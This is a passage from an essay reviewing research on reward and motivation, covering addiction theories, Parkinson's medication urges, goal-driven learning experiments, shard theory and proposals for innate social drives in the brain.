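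In another experiment, cocaine users could press one button for a very low dose of cocaine and another for salt water. They reported that both buttons were worthless and that they had sampled them equally, but they had pressed the cocaine button more. In a similar study, opioid users worked for a dose of morphine that they could not distinguish from a placebo. The users may have felt something too slight to report, but it is hard to argue that they were pursuing a high.

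A study that followed drinkers for ten years provides the closest evidence on how addiction develops. Among those who developed alcohol use disorder, reported wanting increased, while liking remained high and stable. Incentive sensitisation predicts this pattern, but the result does not identify the cause, because Redish's model would also allow wanting to rise without any change in pleasure.

### Objections to sensitisation

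Some critics thought the theory required drugs to become less enjoyable, and pointed out that addicted people often enjoy them as much as ever. Robinson and Berridge reply that the theory only requires wanting to grow more than liking. They accept some of the blame for the misunderstanding, because a diagram in their 1993 paper showed liking decreasing.

A more serious objection was that researchers at first found no sensitisation in rats that could take cocaine for at least six hours a day, even though these rats took large amounts. Researchers later found it when they tested such rats 30 days after the last dose. Rats that take cocaine in short binges, which is closer to how people use it, show stronger sensitisation.

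Other researchers argue that addicted people have too little dopamine activity and take drugs to relieve the distress this causes. Brain scans often find that people with addictions have fewer dopamine receptors of one type. Robinson and Berridge reply that this may be a result of heavy drug use rather than a cause of addiction. They also note that some people become addicted without severe withdrawal, and that many relapse long after withdrawal has ended. They accept that relief from distress motivates much drug use.

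The role of dopamine in opioid addiction is also disputed. Robinson and Berridge (2026), in *Can the incentive-sensitization theory of addiction incorporate addiction to opioid drugs?*, answer yes, but cite researchers who think people can use opioids without involving the dopamine systems the theory depends on. Opioids can raise dopamine by suppressing neurons that normally inhibit dopamine neurons. This does not establish that the rise is essential to opioid addiction, and opioids may differ in this respect.

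Robinson and Berridge are reviewing their own theory, so they are likely to judge it generously. Their explanations for negative results are plausible, and experiments support several of them. But if short-term tolerance or an unfamiliar laboratory can hide sensitisation, failing to find it is only weak evidence against the theory. Researchers can test the theory fairly only if they decide in advance when and where sensitisation should appear.

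### New urges on Parkinson's medication

In ordinary addiction, it is hard to tell whether a difference in the dopamine system led a person to take drugs or resulted from taking them. Treating Parkinson's disease helps separate these possibilities. To help patients move, doctors prescribe L-DOPA, which the body turns into dopamine, or dopamine agonists, which stimulate dopamine receptors directly.

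Before treatment, people with Parkinson's are less likely than others to misuse drugs or develop behavioural addictions. According to Robinson and Berridge, up to 45% of those taking modern dopamine agonists may experience strong new urges. Not all of these urges become addictions, but they can lead to compulsive gambling, sex, shopping, binge eating or internet use.

Some patients instead crave their medication and may visit several neurologists to get extra prescriptions. Studies have found that the craving can continue and even intensify just after a dose, although doctors first assumed that these patients were trying to escape withdrawal. These patients do not necessarily like the medication more than others do.

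Patients first had the urges after they started the medication, so a desire to gamble did not lead them to take it. This is the best reason to think that the medication causes the urges. However, doctors do not assign treatments at random, and a patient's age or the severity of the disease might affect both the prescription and the risk of urges. The most informative comparison is therefore between patients on agonists and similar patients on other treatments for the same disease.

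Brain scans suggest why only some patients develop these problems. When patients with behavioural addictions took L-DOPA and looked at pictures related to their addiction, they released more dopamine in the striatum than other patients on L-DOPA did. Among patients who took too much medication, the amount released was related to how much they wanted the drug but not to how much they liked it. These patients may have been unusually responsive before treatment, so the scans do not prove that medication sensitised them.

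Redish's 2004 rule does not easily explain the gambling. His D arrives with a dose and raises the value of whatever led to it, but patients swallow a tablet and are later drawn to betting. The medication may instead hide the drop in dopamine that normally follows a loss. Suppose a £1 bet returns £1.80 half the time, so the gambler gains £0.80 or loses £1. An ordinary learner's value for the bet settles at −0.1, its true average. If negative errors have only half their usual effect, the value settles at 0.2, so the bet becomes attractive even though it loses money on average.

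The experiment by Steinberg and colleagues makes this plausible. Rats kept going to a port that no longer gave sugar water if a laser activated their dopamine neurons when they expected the sugar water. But the explanation best fits gambling, where losses are frequent. It is less clear how it would account for binge eating.

The explanations predict different outcomes when a patient stops taking the agonist. If the drug had only weakened learning from losses, betting would keep its inflated value until the patient bet again and learned from losing. If the drug was raising κ directly, the urge should fade as the drug leaves the body, even without further bets. Lasting sensitisation should leave some excess desire for months or years. An urge that disappears soon after a patient stops the medication would be strong evidence that the medication caused it, but also evidence against a permanent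 change in the brain.

People also become addicted to gambling without taking any such medication. Robinson and Berridge suggest that uncertainty itself can sensitise the dopamine system. Rats are more strongly attracted to a cue that comes before food half the time than to one that always does. A cached value cannot explain this, because the uncertain cue should have a value of 0.5 and the reliable cue a value of 1. But the uncertain cue keeps producing prediction errors, of 0.5 when food arrives and −0.5 when it doesn't, while a fully predicted reward produces none.

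### Prices and alternatives

Both accounts can make addiction sound like a force that overrides choice. *Alternative Models of Addiction* (Pickard, Ahmed and Foddy, 2015) collects work on another view, in which people use drugs as a means to ends they want. *Rethinking computational models of addiction* argues that models based on prediction errors may not match how people experience addiction.

Much evidence shows that drug use responds to circumstances. People buy less of a drug when its price rises. Addicted people tolerate higher prices but also cut back eventually. Cocaine users offered a choice between cocaine and money choose cocaine less often as the sum increases. Treatment programmes use this by giving patients vouchers for staying off drugs, with some success. Robinson and Berridge themselves report that only 25 to 40% of people who try heroin become addicted, and that many who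 misuse drugs in their teens or twenties stop on their own by their thirties or forties.

Experiments by Serge Ahmed's laboratory show that an alternative reward can change whether rats take cocaine. When each successive reward required more lever presses, rats pressed more for cocaine than for saccharin, which suggests that they valued cocaine more. But when the same rats could choose between a lever for cocaine and one for saccharin, they reliably chose saccharin. Redish suggests that rats press out of habit but make choices by planning, and that the two systems value cocaine differently. Cocaine is also a stimulant, so it may make rats press more regardless of how much they value it. Another laboratory found that a minority of rats choose cocaine even when they have an alternative.

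A person can also keep choosing a drug she sincerely wants to give up even when her dopamine signal is undistorted. People and animals discount delayed rewards steeply at first and more gradually later, so a reward's value is multiplied by roughly 1/(1 + kd), where d is the delay and k measures impatience. Suppose the nurse smokes, and a cigarette is worth 1 to her, while the benefit of refusing it is worth 3 but arrives five days later. With k = 1 per day, the benefit is worth 3/6 = 0.5 when the cigarette is in front of her, so she smokes. Ten days earlier, the cigarette was worth 1/11, or about 0.09, and the benefit 3/16, or about 0.19, so she planned to refuse. If she discounted by the constant factor γ used earlier, she would not change her mind.

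Addicted people discount the future especially steeply. Prompting them to imagine specific future events can reduce both the discounting and their drug use, although it isn't clear that one causes the other.

Redish's model can explain much of this. In his simulations, the chance of choosing the drug depends on the size of the alternative reward and the number of earlier doses, so vouchers should work best early in drug use. The model can also explain why someone stops using drugs after finding a good job or starting a family, provided the drug's value has not grown too large. It less easily explains why rats with plenty of experience of cocaine still prefer saccharin, unless they belong to the majority in which the drug's value does not grow without limit.

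Sensitisation fits more easily with choice. Robinson and Berridge compare it to starvation, which makes food hard to resist without removing the ability to refuse a particular meal. Someone might resist an intense urge many times and still relapse after giving in once. The theory therefore allows prices and alternatives to affect drug use, but it doesn't predict how large a voucher would have to be to outweigh a given urge.

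The view that people use drugs as a means to an end best explains why price affects drug use and why some people are so ingenious at raising money and finding a dealer. A rigid habit could hardly account for that ingenuity. But this view does not by itself explain why a Parkinson's patient with no interest in gambling would want to gamble after starting dopamine medication. The medication could change what the patient wants, and the patient could then pursue it rationally, but explaining the new desire would still require an account of dopamine.

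## Goals adopted on instruction

Dopamine medication can give a patient a new desire by acting directly on the brain, and an instruction can give a person a new goal within seconds. Wolfe's chimpanzees had to learn that they could exchange chips for grapes before they would work for the chips, but people can learn from reaching a meaningless picture as soon as someone tells them it is the target.

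### A target seen once

In *Executive function supports single-shot endowment of value to arbitrary transient goals*, McDougle, Ballard and colleagues (2020) used fractals (abstract computer-generated patterns) as targets. On each trial, volunteers learned which fractal to aim for, made a choice, and saw whether they had reached it. The target changed every time, so they could not build up a history with any one fractal. For comparison, they also made choices for points. They learned from both, but less well from the fractals.

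Molinaro and Collins, in *Human hacks and bugs in the recruitment of reward systems*, repeated the comparison with a different task. Students had to learn which of three keys was correct for each of six images. In some blocks, a correct press produced "+1" and a wrong one "+0". In others, the screen first showed two fractals labelled "Goal" and "Nongoal", and a correct press then produced the goal fractal. One group of 90 students saw a new pair of fractals on every trial, and another group of 93 saw the same pair throughout. The table gives the average share of correct presses.

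| Fractals | Blocks with points | Blocks with goals |
|---|---|---|
| New pair on every trial | 79% | 65% |
| Same pair throughout | 79% | 76% |

Guessing would give 33%. A student who never forgot anything would average about 93%, because she would still have to guess at first.

A fixed reward function does not easily account for the first row. Suppose a student presses J for a carrot and sees the goal fractal. The fractal triggers no innate reward, and she has never seen it before, so r and V(next) are both 0. The prediction error is therefore 0, and pressing J gains no value. The nongoal fractal would have the same effect, so a learner with a fixed reward function would keep guessing. If the goal fractal instead triggers a reward of 1 and α = 0.5, the value of pressing J rises to 0.5 after one success and 0.75 after two.

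However, a student could do well without any reward from the fractal by remembering that J was correct for the carrot and planning to press it again. The table shows that people can learn from an arbitrary target, but only other evidence could show that reaching the target triggers the reward signal.

### Reward signals without a history of reward

McDougle and colleagues used brain scans to look for that evidence. The fractals produced reliable reward-like signals in regions connected with dopamine, much as points did. According to Molinaro and Collins, people whose prefrontal cortex was more active while they took in the goal had more reliable reward signals when they later reached it. McDougle and colleagues suggest that the prefrontal cortex holds the goal and shapes the reward system's response, but they are cautious because the scans show only a correlation.

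The match between fractals and points was incomplete, because prediction errors after fractals were not statistically significant in the dorsomedial striatum. But a whole-brain comparison found no difference between the two, so the signal in that region may have been weaker or just harder to detect.

It is also unclear what the signals represent. In rats, dopamine release in the striatum can follow errors in predicting neutral events. People may also respond to a goal fractal because information is attractive, as it was to the monkeys that chose to learn early how much water was coming. In the task with three keys, a goal fractal after the first guess identifies the correct key, while a nongoal fractal leaves two possibilities. A reward for information could therefore produce a larger response to the goal fractal early in learning. It couldn't explain why people keep pressing the correct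 key once they know it, since they then learn nothing new from the fractal.

The students' reports suggest that reaching a goal felt somewhat rewarding. On a scale from 1 to 5, those who saw new fractals each time rated reaching them at 3.49 on average, compared with 3.69 for points. The students with a fixed pair of fractals gave similar ratings. They had no preference between the two fractals at the start, but by the end they liked the goal fractal 0.65 points more on another five-point scale. Being the goal may have made that fractal attractive, or the students might have come to like it more just because it was familiar. They were right 76% of the time, so they saw it as feedback about three times as often as the other.

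### The cost of keeping a goal in mind

Executive function is the set of abilities used to keep a task in mind and control attention. If the prefrontal cortex has to maintain a goal, people with better executive function should learn better from goals. An earlier version of the same preprint, *Executive modulation of brain reward systems endows goals with value*, reported such a correlation. But a good memory may help with any sort of learning. Among the students who saw new fractals on every trial, those who did better on a separate memory test learned faster from both goals (r = 0.39) and points (r = 0.47).

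In a stronger test, reported in *Reward function compression facilitates goal-dependent reinforcement learning*, Molinaro and Collins (2026) had 54 students learn from one, two, three or four pairs of fractals in different blocks. The screen showed the relevant pair at the start of every trial, so the students never needed to remember more than one pair at a time. As the number of pairs grew, they recognised the goal fractals just as reliably but learned less well, apparently because they were trying to keep track of the whole set. Even with a single pair, they did worse than when learning from points, by 3 to 10 percentage points (95% confidence interval).

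More pairs also make it easier to confuse one fractal with another, so the researchers ran a second experiment that kept the number of pictures the same. It used eight simple figures that varied in shape, colour and fill. In some blocks a single feature identified the goals, such as being filled in. In others, students had to consider all three features. Nobody told the 51 students about these rules, but they learned the correct keys better when one feature was enough, by 3 to 13 percentage points. They also made fewer mistakes recognising the goals in those blocks, but the learning advantage remained after the researchers allowed for this.

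Molinaro and Collins propose that people first hold a goal in working memory, where it competes for space with whatever they are trying to learn. With practice, they reduce the goal to a simple rule, such as "filled figures are good", and store it in long-term memory, so that judging an outcome takes little effort. Students who responded faster to good outcomes also learned better, which fits the proposal, although learning well could equally have made them quicker to recognise success.

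Two further experiments count against simpler accounts. Showing the same goal pictures more often did not improve learning when there were too many to remember, so the pictures were probably not just building up cached values. Learning also suffered when a picture was a goal on one trial and a nongoal on another, which would not have happened if each instruction set the rewards afresh.

An outcome's previous meaning can also affect how people learn. *When 0 is good*, a 2025 conference paper, compared people pursuing the usual "+1" with people pursuing "+0", which normally means failure. Working memory contributed less to learning when people pursued +0, perhaps because they were using some of it to remember that 0 was now good and had less left for remembering the correct responses.

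### Choosing the worst item

In the experiments with fractals, the pictures began with no value. Frömer, Dean Wolf and Shenhav (2019), in *Goal congruency dominates reward value in accounting for behavioral and neural correlates*, studied what happens when a goal conflicts with values people already have. Volunteers rated consumer goods and then saw them in sets of four. In some blocks they had to choose the item they liked most, and in others the one they liked least. Each of the two main studies had 30 volunteers, and those in the second chose while in a brain scanner.

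Suppose a volunteer has rated four items 9, 5, 4 and 3. If she chooses the best, her choice is worth 9 and the other three average 4, a difference of 5. If she chooses the worst, her choice is worth 3 and the others average 6, a difference of −3. A brain region that tracks how rewarding her choice is should respond less when she chooses the worst item than when she chooses the best. If the region instead tracks how well the choice fits her goal, the −3 counts as +3.

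The researchers looked at the ventral striatum and part of the prefrontal cortex, which neuroscientists often call the brain's value network. Its activity rose with how much better the chosen item served the goal than the alternatives did, but was not significantly related to how much more rewarding the chosen item was. Activity was still related to reward in another way, since the network was more active when the set of items as a whole was more attractive, whichever task the volunteer was doing.

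Decision times also depended on the goal. Earlier studies had found that people choose faster from a more attractive set, which looked like a direct effect of reward. Frömer and colleagues found the same when people chose the best item, but when the task was to choose the worst, people were faster with less attractive sets. The same pattern appeared in a follow-up study where people received one of the products.

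These results are harder to relate to learning than McDougle's. Volunteers were judging items, and brain activity during a choice may not be the signal that updates value after an outcome. People also choose more confidently when one item stands out, whether it is the best or the worst, and the network's activity might reflect that confidence. The analysis controlled for decision time, which should remove part of this effect but perhaps not all. The safest conclusion is that activity in these regions is not a direct measure of how much someone likes an item.

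### How a goal could produce reward

One explanation is that a goal rewrites the reward function:

reward = 1 if the outcome matches the current goal, and 0 if it does not

This could also describe a fixed function that takes the current goal as an input. The reward from a salty taste depends on the body's need for sodium, and the reward from a fractal might similarly depend on what a person is trying to do. Calling the function "rewritten" or "fixed" doesn't change its predictions. But either version seems to allow too much reward. If meeting any goal triggered a full reward, a person could get as much reward as she liked by repeatedly deciding to blink and then blinking.

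Juechems and Summerfield offer a more limited account, in which the reward comes from getting closer to a learned set point. They point out that people work hard to win a race or climb a mountain when finishing seems to be the only reward, and will even finish things at a loss. *Goal-Driven Cognition in the Brain* (2014) makes the related proposal that costs and benefits matter a great deal while people are weighing up possible goals, but that progress towards the goal dominates once they have committed to one. This would explain why someone who would never have started a project had they known its true cost may still insist on finishing it.

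With a fractal, the person reaches the goal in one step, so closing the distance and matching the goal bring the same reward. In a longer task, the two rewards can differ. Suppose the nurse decides to run 20 km this week, in runs of 5 km. The table compares three possible sources of reward, scaled so that each gives a total of 20 when she reaches her target.

| Run | Total distance | Only reaching the target is rewarding | Getting closer is rewarding | Running itself is rewarding |
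|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 km | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 10 km | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 3 | 15 km | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 4 | 20 km | 20 | 5 | 5 |
| 5 | 25 km | 0 | −5 | 5 |

A learner who values only completion gets no reward during the first three runs, although she may look forward to it. The fifth run takes her past the set point of 20 km, so if only getting closer is rewarding, she should stop at 20 km. That seems wrong for many goals, since few people are sorry to have run further than they planned. A set point that works in only one direction would give 0 for the fifth run instead of −5, but it would then resemble a target she has finished with.

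Alternatively, the reward function may not change. Reaching the target may be rewarding because it brings approval, a sense of competence or payment. The fractal would then be a new goal pursued only as a means to existing rewards, some of which could be innate.

### Testing whether a goal is an end

In Rigoli's terms, the students certainly had the goal of producing the right fractal, but it may have been only a means and not an end. An experimenter could test this with a form of devaluation, by removing whatever else success might bring and checking whether people still learn from success.

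Payment is the easiest motive to remove. The students in Molinaro and Collins's experiments received course credit for taking part, so a correct press earned them nothing extra. Some may still have thought that careless work would lose them their credit. They also took part online, on their own devices, with no experimenter watching. This makes approval a less likely motive, but people can want to please someone who isn't there. A stricter test would be to tell volunteers halfway through that the recording had failed and that nobody would see their answers. If they then stopped learning from the fractals, the fractals had been a means to approval or to being helpful.

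A sense of competence is harder to remove from the experiment, because reaching a target is usually a sign of doing well. An experimenter could separate competence from reaching the target by telling participants that, on some trials, the computer will show the goal fractal at random. If matching the goal is rewarding in itself, the reward system should respond to a randomly shown goal fractal much as it does to an equally unexpected one that the participant earned. If the reward comes from a sense of competence, the random fractal should produce little response.

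Such a result would matter for the idea of a fixed reward function because, if competence is innately rewarding, people could inherit a single reward for succeeding at whatever they attempt, and instructions would only change what counts as success. Rigoli includes competence among the innate motives that psychologists have proposed, though he finds the evidence clearest for social motives, curiosity and motives related to curiosity. A reward for competence could also explain why deciding to blink is so unsatisfying, since blinking takes no skill.

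The explanations could all be partly right. A student might begin a task for course credit, start to enjoy getting better at it, and end up liking the picture itself. The growing preference for the goal fractal is consistent with that last step, but a rating at the end of the session does not show that she would work to see the fractal again after the task was over. A choice test some days later, with no instructions and nothing to gain, would be more convincing.

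### A running record

A goal set by an experimenter lasts a few seconds and comes with immediate feedback, but many of the goals people choose for themselves, such as being fit or living well, are vague and distant. Ainslie (2024), in *Behavioral proxies compete by the time courses of their rewards*, argues that people can't observe such goals directly, so they rely on proxies, and that easily read proxies tend to prevail over others. He calls this quality "legibility", a term from the article he is commenting on.

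Ainslie's argument also addresses the problem of the blink. Because people can reward themselves in imagination, a proxy that need not predict anything in the outside world is like a paper currency, which loses its value if anyone can print it. To keep its value, a proxy must be legible and must stand out from its rivals, a quality Ainslie calls singularity. A striking coincidence or support from an authority might make it stand out. A proxy that makes a good story can then become a goal in its own right.

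Suppose the nurse takes up running to get fit, and her best time for 5 km falls from 31:20 to 29:50. She cannot easily tell from day to day whether she is fitter, but she can read her time on her watch. She could plausibly still be chasing her record long after she has stopped thinking about fitness. The 2026 experiments provide a possible mechanism. "Under 30 minutes" is a rule with one feature, so she can remember it easily and judge each run at a glance. Molinaro and Collins connect their results with value capture, a philosophical term for the way people gradually come to pursue simple measures at the expense of the richer values behind them. But the students in the experiments could not choose their goals, so the results show that simple goals make learning easier but do not show that people keep them for longer.

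Her watch could just as easily give her best time on a Tuesday, in the rain or since she bought new shoes, so legibility alone would not pick out this record. If all of these counted, she could break a record almost every week, and breaking one would soon mean little. Singularity explains why she might care about 5 km, since it is a standard distance that other runners recognise. That explanation is reasonable but easy to give after the event. To test it, someone would have to rate how much various records stand out before runners adopt any of them, and then see which ones the runners keep.

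The example also suggests that Ainslie's account leaves out the role of improvement. In a few years the nurse will probably stop getting faster. Her record will be as legible and singular as before, but she may lose interest in it because she can no longer improve. The set-point account predicts this better, since a distance that never shrinks brings no reward. She might keep running by switching to a record for her age group, a target she can still approach.

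She may also pursue her record at the expense of the fitness it was meant to measure, for example by running on an injured knee to save a few seconds. A milder test of her motive would be to tell her that the course where she set her record was 200 metres short. The news doesn't change how fit she is, so if it badly disappoints her, she wanted the record for more than the fitness it measured, though she may have wanted it for her friends' admiration rather than for itself.

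## Social and moral values

A volunteer can adopt a picture as a goal within seconds and drop it when the experiment ends, whereas a nurse can care about a friend for decades without being instructed to. People everywhere care about friends, status and fairness, but this does not show that evolution made these things rewarding, as it did sweetness. Sugar activates a receptor on the tongue, and the body has no receptor for friendship or injustice. To notice that a colleague has treated her unfairly, the nurse has to understand rotas, promises and other people's intentions, all of which she had to learn about.

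### Shard theory

In 2022 two AI researchers, Quintin Pope and Alex Turner, proposed that the genome directly specifies very little of people's social and moral values. Their shard theory assumes that the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, starts with roughly random local connections and has to learn nearly everything. It also assumes that the cortex learns partly by predicting upcoming sensory input, and that simple circuits deeper in the brain, built by the genome, send out reward when, for example, sugar reaches the tongue.

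Pope and Turner's main example is a baby with a pouch of juice. The baby happens to grab the pouch and drink, and the sugar triggers a reward. The reward strengthens whatever mental activity came just before it, such as the impulse to grab a pouch in plain view. Later the baby turns round to reach a pouch behind it, and the reward strengthens that too. Once the baby has learned where things usually are, it can plan a trip to where the juice was yesterday, and a successful trip strengthens this kind of planning.

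Pope and Turner call the resulting bundle of tendencies a shard. The shard becomes active in situations like those where the reward occurred, and then "bids" for plans that lead to juice. Other shards bid for other plans, and behaviour depends on how the bids combine.

The same process could produce a value like friendship. CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the Berkeley research centre where Turner then worked, describes a person whose reward circuits respond when a friend smiles. The reward strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as deciding to meet the friend or tell a joke. Over the years these tendencies could grow into what we would call caring about the friend, although the genome supplied only a reaction to smiles.

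On this view, a person's values need not be consistent. Filan (2023), in a podcast interview with Pope, contrasts the ruthless pursuit of a single objective with a mishmash of desires that different situations activate. A man who is generous to his friends and mean to his employees may have received different rewards in the two settings.

*Shard Theory*, a 2022 overview by David Udell, suggests studying what values a person develops when their experiences or innate reward circuits change. This is a sensible programme, but the theory has no equation for the strength of a bid and no rule for counting shards. This makes it easier to test the theory's assumptions than to use it to predict what a particular person will value.

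### A concept with no fixed address

Turner supported the theory by arguing that the genome can't contain wiring instructions for neurons whose role depends on later learning. For example, even if animals that feared death left more descendants, evolution could attach a negative reward to the thought of dying only if a circuit detected that thought. But a child learns the concept of death from experience and conversation, and the neurons that come to represent it will probably differ from one child to the next.

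Turner compares this to the problem of an engineer who wants an AI system to value trees. The system will probably learn a concept of a tree, but the engineer doesn't know before training which parts of the network will represent it.

Nerve cells from the eye reach predictable places in the brain, so genes could build a simple detector for cute faces and connect it to reward. By Turner's argument, genes could not do the same for the thought of one's family, for cheating on a partner or for another person's higher status.

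Turner argues that a circuit cannot rely on concepts being in similar places in most people's brains, because the brains of people born blind organise themselves very differently. A circuit that checked the usual place for thoughts about people would miss them in blind people, who also care about others. This is a good argument against a fixed location, but it does not rule out a circuit that learns where those thoughts are.

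Turner has also become less certain. In 2022 he put the chance that the genome has access to several interesting kinds of thought at about 8%, and he later lowered it to 3%. In October 2024 he raised it to 30% after learning of gradient routing, a method that directs chosen kinds of learning into chosen parts of an artificial network. Nobody has shown that genes do this in the cortex, but if they did, learned concepts would be in at least roughly predictable places.

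### Adaptations and twins

The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller replied that shard theory revives the idea of the mind as a blank slate. He argued that genes can build complex motives in the same way they build hearts and spines, without a finished one as a template, because variants that build a slightly better version spread.

Pope and Turner answered that they were describing a constraint on how genes shape values, not denying that genes do so. I think the comparison with the heart misses their point, because developing heart cells respond to chemical signals found in every normal embryo, whereas the concept of a promise exists only in a brain that has learned it.

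Miller's other evolutionary point is harder to dismiss. Genes can work through anything reliably present in a child's surroundings. In the late 1980s Leda Cosmides and John Tooby argued that the genome need not encode space or gravity in full, since every child will encounter them. Every surviving child also encounters faces, voices and carers. A gene could therefore help produce a social value by influencing what the child learns from them, without encoding the finished concept.

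Miller also cites the heritability of values. Heritability is the share of the differences between people in a given population that goes with genetic differences. Researchers often estimate it by comparing identical twins, who share nearly all their genes, with fraternal twins, who share about half of the genes that vary:

heritability = 2 × (correlation between identical twins − correlation between fraternal twins)

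Suppose identical twins' scores on a political questionnaire correlate at 0.6 and fraternal twins' at 0.4. Heritability is then 2 × (0.6 − 0.4) = 0.4. The remaining 0.2 of the identical twins' resemblance would come from shared upbringing. The calculation assumes, among other things, that identical twins' upbringings aren't more similar than fraternal twins' in ways that affect their politics.

Miller cites a 2015 meta-analysis of 17,804 traits and more than 14 million twin pairs, which found that average heritability was 49% and that shared upbringing typically had little effect. Miller puts the heritability of political values and of the main personality traits at about 40%, and lists studies that found genetic influence on religious belief, moral intuitions and parenting.

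These estimates are strong evidence against the view that differences in values come only from experience, but they don't show that the values are innate. Genes build five fingers on each hand, but the heritability of finger number is low because most differences among adults come from accidents. Conversely, support for a political party can be heritable although no gene could have evolved to favour that party. A gene might make someone more anxious or sociable, which would affect whom they meet and which arguments appeal to them.

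Pope and Turner guessed that genes explain about half of the variation in a typical trait, including values. They said their theory does not predict a particular figure, though it probably rules out extreme genetic determinism. Twin studies therefore cannot distinguish their account from one with many specific innate motives.

Miller argued that if genes set up a few rewards before birth and experience did the rest, heritability should fall as children grow up. Instead, it often rises. The heritability of intelligence increases from about 20% in infancy to about 80% in adulthood, and one study found that the heritability of helpful behaviour rose between the ages of two and seven.

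Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, gives a convincing explanation of this rise. A sheltered child whose innate rewards would make authoritarian ideas appealing can't adopt them until she hears of them. As an adult, she chooses her own friends and books, so she is more likely to encounter such ideas. Learning then increases the effect of her genes. Some innate rewards also change with age, most obviously at puberty.

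### How a gosling learns whom to follow

Byrnes agrees with Pope and Turner that people learn their concepts from scratch, but he thinks the genome provides dozens of innate drives, several of them social. He estimates that describing the innate reward circuits would take thousands of lines of computer code, while describing everything an adult likes would take millions or billions.

Byrnes still has to explain how an innate drive gets linked to the right learned concept. In *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, which he last revised in 2025, he works through the example of imprinting. Goslings follow a conspicuous object they see between about 13 and 16 hours after hatching. The object is nearly always their mother, but it can be a boot or a box.

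Byrnes suggests that a simple visual detector in the gosling's brain responds to anything roughly like a mother. During those few hours, the detector sends a training signal to a second circuit, which receives much richer visual information and learns what the particular object looks like. The training then stops for good, and the gosling is rewarded from then on for being near whatever the second circuit recognises.

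If the circuit's "mother" score for a boot starts at 0 and each signal moves it halfway towards 1, the score is 0.875 after three signals and stays there once the training stops. If the boot were only a cue for food or warmth, its value would then fade under the temporal-difference rule, because the boot never feeds or warms the gosling. But the boot's score helps to determine the reward itself, so failed predictions don't reduce it, and the gosling has acquired a lasting reward for an object that its genes could not have described.

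Byrnes says he has not read the research on imprinting deeply and offers this as an exercise, not an established mechanism. It would also need changes to explain human attachments. A commenter on the Alignment Forum copy of *Symbol grounding & human social instincts* points out that people keep loving a child as the child grows. A circuit that stopped learning after a few hours would recognise only the newborn. If it kept learning, something would have to prevent the attachment from fading or drifting to the wrong person.

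In *Social drives 1* (2025), Byrnes uses spiders to explain how a thought could trigger a reward. Genes can build a crude detector for a large spider in view, but not one for a spider that has crawled behind the sofa. The thought of a hidden spider might be unpleasant at first because it resembles the sight of one. But if the thought triggered no reward of its own, the fear would fade through extinction, and a person would soon feel better just by closing her eyes.

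Byrnes therefore proposes that a learned predictor sits between the person's concepts and the innate reward circuit. The crude detector trains the predictor, which can trigger a real negative reward even when she only thinks of a spider. In an earlier post, *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024), he says that this predictor learns only while she is paying attention to what she sees. Hours in which a hidden spider does nothing would therefore not teach the predictor that hidden spiders are harmless.

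### From a face to a friend

Byrnes applies the same idea to people. Crude detectors for faces, voices and eye contact train a circuit that becomes active whenever someone is thinking of another person. Other predictors learn from a person's own feelings. One, for example, learns to predict a cringe from a punch in the stomach. Seeing someone else take a punch activates some of the same concepts, so the predictor responds weakly to that too. This response gives the reward circuit some information about what the other person feels, without the circuit having to represent fists or stomachs.

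As a rough formula, Byrnes's proposed circuit works like this:

reward = importance of the person × friend or enemy × how the person seems to feel

Suppose the nurse sees a friend in pain. If friendship counts as 1, the pain as −1 and the friend's importance as 0.5, her reward is −0.5, and she has a reason to help. If the person is an enemy, friendship counts as −1 and her reward is 0.5, so she enjoys the sight. Byrnes divides the results into four kinds.

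| | The other person is thinking about something else | The other person is thinking about you |
|---|---|---|
| Friend | Sympathy: you want them to be happy | Approval: you want them to think well of you |
| Enemy | Schadenfreude: you enjoy their suffering | Provocation: you want to pick a fight |

He argues that the second column needs no additional circuit. Eye contact and a friendly "hey" strongly activate the existing circuit, and they happen when the other person is thinking about you. If the person looks pleased at such moments, you learn to want their good opinion as well as their happiness. Somebody who reacts strongly to eye contact but hardly notices people in the distance might therefore care more about admiration than about others' welfare.

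Byrnes gives several reasons for thinking the wish for admiration is innate. Children show it very early. It seems to exist in every culture, but it varies in strength within a culture and appears to be nearly absent in some psychopaths. He also says he would be happier to learn that the actor Tom Hanks secretly admired him than that an obscure official did, even if the official could do more for his career.

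The last example is weak evidence, because a lifetime of seeing people treat celebrities as important could have the same effect. Variation within a culture is somewhat better evidence. Byrnes reasons that if seeking admiration were just a useful habit, nearly everyone would learn it, as nearly everyone learns to scratch an itch with their fingernails. But seeking admiration works much better for some children than for others, so a learned habit could also vary.

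The theory helps explain some less admirable behaviour. A friend's pain triggers a negative reward in the nurse, which she can escape by helping, by looking away, or by convincing herself that the friend is fine or deserved it. Byrnes thinks the wish for approval helps keep people from looking away, since others admire compassion.

He calls the basic division between learned concepts and innate drives "rock-solid", but describes his specific social circuits as speculative and oversimplified. In the latest version of the work, *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026), he still presents his answer as a sketch. Nobody has found the neurons that he thinks distinguish friends from enemies. Until someone does, a circuit with three adjustable quantities can be made to fit a great deal of social behaviour that has already been observed.

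### Snakes and flowers

An experiment by the psychologists Michael Cook and Susan Mineka shows how genes can guide learning without fixing its result. Laboratory-raised rhesus monkeys that were not afraid of snakes watched films of another monkey reacting with terror. Cook and Mineka had edited the films so that the same kind of terror seemed to be a response either to a toy snake or to artificial flowers.

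Monkeys that saw the terror paired with the snake became afraid of snakes, but those that saw it paired with flowers did not become afraid of flowers. The flowers might have been harder to notice or remember, so Cook and Mineka taught other monkeys to use the filmed snakes and flowers as signals in a task for food. The monkeys learned equally well with both, so the difference seems to be specific to fear.

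The result fits best with a bias in learning. A fully innate fear of snakes would have appeared without a film, and a learner that connected any object with any fright would have learned to fear the flowers too. The bias could come from a crude innate detector for snake-like shapes that makes fear easier to learn.

This experiment is a problem for a version of shard theory in which the innate circuits provide only a few basic rewards, such as sugar and pain. It does not refute Turner's argument about concepts, because a simple visual circuit could detect a snake's characteristic shape, and unfairness has no such shape. The experiment supports Miller's general claim that evolution prepares animals to learn some fears, but gives little reason to extend that claim to moral ideas.

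### Helpers and hinderers

Experiments with infants seemed to provide the missing evidence. In 2007 Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom showed six- and ten-month-old infants a wooden shape with eyes that was struggling up a hill. One character pushed it up and another pushed it down. Given a choice between the two characters, 26 of the 28 infants reached for the helper.

The infants had gained nothing from either character, so past rewards from the helper could not explain their choice. If the result was reliable, the infants either had an innate preference for helpful behaviour or had learned a surprisingly general one from half a year of being fed and comforted.

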